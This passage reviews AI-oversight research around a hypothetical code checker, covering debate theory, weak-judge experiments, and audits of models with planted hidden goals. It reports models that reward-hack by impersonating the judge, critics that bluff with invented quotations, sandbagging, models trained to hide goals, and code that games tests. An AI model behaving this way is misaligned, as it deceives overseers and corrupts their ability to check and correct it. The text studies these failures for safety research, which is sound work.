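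Step 1 assumes that the AI model represents whether code is correct, even when no person can tell. The readout only needs this representation to exist in linear form, so the developers wouldn't have to find it, which makes the requirement weaker than a probe's. But the original model and its imitation of the reviewer must represent correctness in the same way. The reviewer must also notice each important kind of flaw at least occasionally, unless the developers can assume that it is linked to another kind.

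### Learning from a judge whose standard is unknown

Most of the theory of debate assumes that both debaters know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this from verdicts. The paper calls the judge's rule a verifier, which takes a question and a complete exchange of arguments and returns a verdict of 0 or 1. The right answer to a question is the verdict that one debater, the Proposer, can get the verifier to return no matter how the other debater, the Responder, replies.

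A verifier class is the set of rules the judge might be using. The debaters know the class but not which rule the judge actually uses. In each round they receive a question, the Proposer predicts the answer, and both sides argue. They then see the judge's verdict but never the right answer. A round counts as a mistake if the Proposer's prediction was wrong.

The debate learning dimension, d, measures how hard a class of verifiers is to learn. It is defined using a tree of every possible series of debates. At each branching point, the debaters choose a prediction and arguments, and an adversary chooses the verdict and the next question. The adversary's verdicts so far must be consistent with at least one verifier in the class. Each complete branch is scored by the debaters' number of mistakes, according to whichever consistent verifier gives the highest number. The dimension is the highest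 score the adversary can guarantee, however the debaters play. Lechner and colleagues prove that cooperating debaters who don't use randomness can always limit their mistakes to d but can't guarantee fewer.

If the debaters oppose each other, what they try to optimize makes a large difference. Suppose the same question comes up in all T rounds, and each debater has two possible arguments, 0 and 1. One of the Proposer's arguments is decisive. The other lets the Responder control the verdict:

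| Proposer's argument | Verdict if the Responder replies 0 | Verdict if the Responder replies 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Right answer | Right answer |
| Other | 0 | 1 |

The Proposer doesn't know the right answer or which argument is decisive, so it has four combinations of answer and argument to try. It starts with one at random, keeps it as long as the verdict matches its prediction, and switches to an untried combination after a loss.

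The Responder loses a round whenever the verdict matches the Proposer's prediction. In the worst case, the Proposer always uses the decisive argument, and the Responder loses all T rounds whatever it does. A Responder that minimizes its worst-case loss could therefore use any strategy, including repeating the Proposer's prediction. If it does this, then with probability 1/4 the Proposer starts with both the wrong answer and the wrong argument, and the Responder's reply makes the verdict match the prediction. The Proposer then never switches and is wrong in every round. The expected number of mistakes is at least T/4, or 250 in 1,000 rounds.

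If the Responder minimizes regret, meaning the losses it could have avoided, it always replies with the opposite of the prediction. This defeats every combination except the right one. The Proposer then loses an average of (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 rounds before it finds the right combination, and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the debates continue.

A Responder that agrees with its opponent counts as optimal only on a technicality, and rewarding it for each win would probably teach it to disagree. The example is therefore more useful for deciding which guarantee theorists should look for than for predicting how trained debaters will behave. But it does show that the Proposer may win repeatedly only because nobody tried to refute it.

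### Cooperation and wrong verdicts

Lechner and colleagues also describe a case where opposed debaters fail even if they minimize regret. One question has an unknown answer, but the judge's verdict reveals it whatever the debaters argue. Every other question has the known answer 0, but the Proposer has to guess which argument will support it. In the worst case, no Proposer can avoid losing half of the rounds on those other questions. A Proposer that always guesses the answer to the first question at random, without learning from the verdict, does no worse than this, so it still counts as optimal. If the first question comes up in all T rounds, this Proposer makes T/2 mistakes on average, while cooperating debaters make at most one.

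They suggest that training with cooperating agents deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters share the aim of minimizing mistakes, and the verdicts don't show when a mistake has happened, so developers can't reward the models directly for achieving it. If developers could give models the aim of answering correctly, they would already have solved the problem that debate is meant to address.

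The theory also covers a judge who sometimes departs from the real rule. If this happens in at most k rounds, cooperating debaters can keep the expected number of mistakes to 16kd. For some classes, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every prediction, the corresponding bound is

k + O(√(kL) + L),

where L is the Littlestone dimension, the counterpart of d. Each wrong label there costs only about one extra mistake in the long run.

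The lower bound comes from an example like a search for a bug. Suppose a program either works on all 4d possible inputs or fails on exactly one, and each round of debate can try two inputs. If the judge makes no errors, the debaters can try every input in 2d rounds, and they make d mistakes by alternating their predictions during the search. If the judge instead overlooks the first k demonstrations of the bug, the debaters have to try each input more than k times before they can rule it out. For k = 100 and d = 10, the proof gives about 1,000 expected mistakes in 4,000 rounds, so the debaters are wrong in about 25% of the rounds even though the judge is wrong in at most 2.5%.

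The damage depends heavily on when the judge errs. If the judge overlooked each demonstration at random with a probability of 10%, three attempts at the same input would all miss the bug only 0.1% of the time. Lechner and colleagues give another example, in which errors can remove all the information from the verdicts. The same answer is right in every round, and random arguments lead an accurate judge to it 75% of the time. If a third of the verdicts are always wrong, the judge picks the right answer in only (2/3) × 75% = 50% of the rounds, and the debaters can do no better than guess. If only a tenth were wrong, the judge would pick it in 67.5% of the rounds, and a majority vote would eventually find it.

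A consistent blind spot is a different problem, because the verifier defines the right answer. If the judge always approves code with a certain bug, whatever the debaters point out, approval is the right answer under that judge's rule, and the debaters will learn it without making any mistakes by this measure. The developers could instead exclude such rules from the class and count each of these verdicts as an error, but then k and the bound on mistakes would grow each time the bug came up.

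### Random, known and learnable errors

The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether learning can correct a reviewer's mistakes, which depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern and who knows that pattern.

| Kind of error | What happens if developers train on the verdicts | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with the reviewer usually right | The errors tend to average out | More verdicts on the same code |
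| Follows a pattern that the developers know | The model learns the mistake | An accurate model of the reviewer's beliefs, or corrected labels |
| Follows a pattern that the model can learn but the developers don't know | The model learns the mistake | Evidence that doesn't share the reviewer's blind spot |

Developers could find out which kind of error they have by planting bugs and asking several reviewers to judge the same programs independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses 30% of the bugs. If the misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss about 9%, and a majority of nine reviewers will miss about 10%. If all of them miss the same 30%, adding reviewers won't help. Asking one person to judge the same code again after a long gap would help separate lapses of attention from stable habits.

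A further test would be to train a model to predict from the code alone which bugs the reviewers will miss. If it succeeded on new programs, the reviewers' mistakes would be learnable, and a code checker trained on their verdicts could learn them too. Failure would be weaker evidence, because a more capable model might find a pattern this one missed.

Belief models need their own test. The developers could ask reviewers what they believed about each program as well as whether they approved it. They would fit a belief model to some kinds of bug, then use it to correct the verdicts on other kinds, whose true labels they had kept hidden. Success across many reviewers and kinds of bug would support Lang and Forré's approach. If the corrections worked only for the kinds of bug used to fit the model, the developers would still need outside evidence for each new kind. Buhl and colleagues' argument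 for debate, which assumes good human input, would need the same kind of evidence about reviewers who had heard both sides.

These experiments cannot include a kind of bug that nobody has recognized. The developers have to assume that reviewers fail on such bugs in the same ways as on the bugs in the tests.

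## Whether trained language models meet these assumptions

Researchers can test parts of these assumptions on tasks where they know the right answer and the judge doesn't, or on models in which they have planted a goal. In most of these experiments, a weaker language model replaces the human reviewer.

### Debate when the judge can see everything

In the early experiments, the debaters could read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Michael (2024) reports in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that human judges did better after hearing two skilled human debaters than after consultancy, in which a single speaker argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Later studies got the same result with AI debaters, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) extended it to models trained to debate. But when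 Google DeepMind tried tasks where the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model, the gains were small or absent.

The story experiments test whether debaters can pass on facts that the judge lacks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges who, like code reviewers, can see the whole solution but need help checking it. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic.

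The table gives debate's gain in macro-F1 points. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
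| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge approved bad solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected good ones about as often as before. For the code checker, that would mean better labels on code with hidden bugs, with little increase in wrong rejections of code that looks odd but is correct.

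In both failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had nothing useful to add. The judge also checked solutions less often, although the debate theorems assume a judge who checks the last step. When the judge, gpt-oss-20B, reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself 67 to 82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31%, and the judge mostly summarized what each side had claimed.

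Five pairings are too few to establish the cause. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers say that the judge needs a minimum level of capability for debate to help. Their data also fit that explanation, because among the three judges of code, debate helped only the one that could solve the most problems alone.

### How much one critique does

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the whole debate in 94 to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap on code, so the benefit came from independent criticism, not just more text.

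The experiment therefore tests assisted evaluation as much as debate. It supports the assumption in recursive reward modeling that a model's help can improve an evaluator's verdicts. Earlier studies that Elasky and colleagues review found that people also caught more flaws in summaries and code when they had a model's critique, although the critiques included invented problems. One of those studies found that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to critique. Whether a model's help remains sufficient over many levels of recursion depends on whether critiques improve as fast as the work becomes harder to critique.

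None of these experiments tests recursion beyond one level. The critic helps a judge, but nobody uses the judge's verdicts to train the next critic. Shin and colleagues' experiment ran for twelve rounds but had no evaluator. So these studies don't test whether evaluators catch errors faster than delegation adds them. A test would have to measure, at every level, the share of the assistants' errors that the evaluator catches.

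### What happens when models train on the verdicts

A judge that labels a fixed set of answers more accurately doesn't guarantee a better model, because training pushes the model toward whatever answers the judge will approve. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of other models and then scored them with a "gold-standard" judge. Only the models trained by judges that reasoned before deciding got high scores, and they did so by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also did well on a widely used public benchmark. The gold-standard judge was itself a language model, so its high scores don't establish that the answers were true.

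Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, avoided this by using mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model's reward for a solution was the share of eight judge votes in favor of it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution. They never used the true answers in training either version, so they could track whether solutions were correct separately from how the judge voted.

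In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert text impersonating the judge or an opponent, and 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable mistakes predicts this failure, except that the model learned to cause the judge's errors, not just predict them.

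With debate, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth about as well for much longer, and accuracy didn't collapse. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model rewarded for true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. That figure comes from four debate runs, three baseline runs and a single run with true answers, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty. Lasting accuracy matters more in practice than peak accuracy, because developers without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

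However, the debates were not very honest. When the critic could write as much as it liked, it soon won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think players trained through debate learn to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them. They had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it did so less and less because its reward came from attacking them.

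They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic now bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debates with the normal judge, where an extra turn had made no difference.

Two further results may help explain why debate stopped short of the 77.3%. Both come from training only the critic, using the true answers, with the solutions frozen. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it also had to convince the judge of the right verdict. Debate assumes that a model that knows the truth can get a weaker judge to see it, and in this experiment convincing the judge was harder than classifying the solutions.

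The other result, on learning bias, came from repeating the training with a fifth as many problems. The model rewarded for true answers earned much more reward on training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for the baseline, so ways of persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less from question to question than the mathematics does. This counts against the hope that the truth is always the easier rule to learn. A code checker that can already recognize a bug is in a better position, though, because it doesn't have to learn a new skill to report one.

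Prover-estimator debate has fared worse so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play it on questions about long stories, with a stronger model checking the final claims. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's reward was mostly negative. The larger models showed no steady improvement either. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims drifted from the original one, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%.

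Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee requires stable arguments and a capable estimator, and the models in Guan and Hou's experiment met neither condition. Guan and Hou attribute this more to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training works than to the size of the models. But they used small models and shallow debates, so their experiment can't establish which matters more. It also didn't get far enough to test obfuscated arguments.

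### Models told to answer wrongly

An oversight scheme should also work on a model that starts out unreliable. Kenton and colleagues prompted their model to give wrong answers and then trained it as before. At first it followed the prompt, and sometimes mentioned in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. After training, it no longer followed the prompt and reached about the same peak accuracy as a model without one, with or without debate. When the critic also had instructions to mislead a weakened judge, it kept reporting errors that didn't exist and the judge kept accepting them, but the solutions still became more accurate.

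Kenton and colleagues tested whether rewarding a model for convincing a judge would overcome its tendency to answer wrongly. It did when the tendency came from a prompt. A tendency that came from training might be harder to remove, and the researchers call their test relatively mild.

A model may also hide its capabilities when nobody can reward it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 auditing game, auditors who could only observe behavior failed to identify the models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Cases like this are the main reason to examine a model's internals.

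### Audits of planted goals

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal of pleasing its reward model, so it closely resembles an evaluation simulator. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. This result doesn't show how much interpretability tools contributed, because sparse autoencoders were only one of several techniques available.

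Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools more systematically. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and also trained them not to confess. An AI investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5) questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. The researchers varied which tool the investigator had in addition to chat.

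With chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had another model write many opening passages, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Its success rate was highest, up to 86.6%, on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, so much of its success seems to have come from traces of the training data.

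Internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models given the stronger kind, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool, which shifted activations in the direction of honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because it led models to confess to faults they didn't have.

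Two cases help explain these averages. In one, the model was biased against AI regulation. The investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But two tools that used only the model's behavior succeeded in 15.

Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that merely produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Relying on an audit therefore means assuming both that a clue exists and that someone can use it to form the right hypothesis.

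### How the planting affects the result

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They trained each habit in different ways, adjusting the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

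Activation oracles recovered the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but 10.8% of the time in the most realistic versions, where the researchers had worked the habit into the model's original preference training. They recovered it 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's answers. The best results generally required comparing a model with an earlier copy that lacked the habit, but developers of a new code checker may have no copy that they know to be honest.

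Planted goals may not always be easier to find than real ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that crude training can damage a model's other abilities, and measures the damage in 19 models from the same collection. A tool that reads a model's intermediate activations as words found the planted habit more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage may therefore hide a planted behavior as well as expose it, but this is only a correlation, and the pattern was clearest for that one tool.

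### From planted goals to ordinary ones

When a tool misses a planted goal, researchers know that it has failed because they know the goal is there. Finding a planted goal is weaker evidence that the tool would find goals learned in ordinary training, which may leave different traces. Planted goals are also limited to those that somebody thought of and could describe.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviors that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. It had evidently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic, a shortcut that could mislead a code checker.

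The researchers collected many such cases and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. They gave it either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied, though all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviors.

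Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that a planted habit often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as submarines in a conversation about cooking. The cause of an ordinary behavior is usually already in the prompt, so its presence in the activations is unsurprising. The tools' reports nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behavior but rarely connected them. One tool's reports stated the connection explicitly in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit mattered.

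For the code checker, a tool might likewise show that the model represents both Y and H without showing which one decides the answer. The ideal test described earlier would change one estimate and leave the other alone. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that alter activations because using them would come too close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Their finding therefore counts against identifying a goal by reading activations alone, but it doesn't show whether altering them would work.

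The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well. So a code checker's account of its own reasons may be based on what anyone could learn from its behavior.

### A direct test of identification

Kenton and colleagues come closest to testing identification, because they measured truth and verdict separately throughout training. But they didn't set aside cases where the two differ and ask which one the finished model follows. An experiment on code could do this for every scheme:

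1. Collect code of all four kinds. Tests and proofs supply Y, and a weaker model stands in for the reviewer and supplies H. Set aside whole categories of bug, such as all timing errors, for the final test.
2. Train copies of one model under each scheme: the reviewer's verdicts alone, verdicts after a critique, verdicts after a debate, verdicts with assistants trained over several levels, and rewards that also depend on the model's internals.
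3. Record the final verdict of each scheme, H′, on the code set aside. The cases where H′ still differs from Y are the distinguishing cases that the scheme has failed to remove.
4. Test each finished model on those cases, without a critic or an assistant.

The four rules that fit the labels on plain code would give four different results, with H′ in place of H:

| Rule the model follows | Accuracy on hidden bugs | Accuracy on odd-but-right code |
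|---|---|---|
| Report Y | 100% | 100% |
| Report H′ | 0% | 0% |
| Approve only if Y and H′ are both 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Approve if at least one is 1 | 0% | 100% |

Both columns are necessary, since a model that rejects everything would look perfect on hidden bugs.

Suppose debate cuts the share of timing errors that the reviewer misses from 30% to 10%. If the trained model approves nearly all the errors the reviewer still misses, debate has improved the labels, but the model is still an evaluation simulator. If the model rejects most of them, it is following the truth in cases where its evaluator could not.

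The researchers should run each scheme in two versions, one that trains only on code where the verdicts are right and one that trains on all the verdicts. The first shows which rule the learning bias favors when several fit, and the second shows whether the model still learns to report the truth when some of the evaluator's verdicts are wrong. They should also repeat every run from different random starts. If some runs produce "report Y" and others produce "report H′", the scheme has not identified the goal, even if the average result looks good.

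For interpretability, the researchers could add two models whose goals they know, one trained on Y and one on H across all four kinds of code. Auditors would study both models only on plain code and then say which is which, so any success beyond chance would have to come from examining the internals. A third model could report Y when one reviewer's name appears at the top of a file and H when another's does. If a probe trained on files with the first name still found Y on files with the second, the model would have kept an estimate of the truth while giving the reviewer's answer. The auditors would then try the same tools on the models from the main experiment, whose goals nobody had planted, and check their conclusions against the held-out cases.
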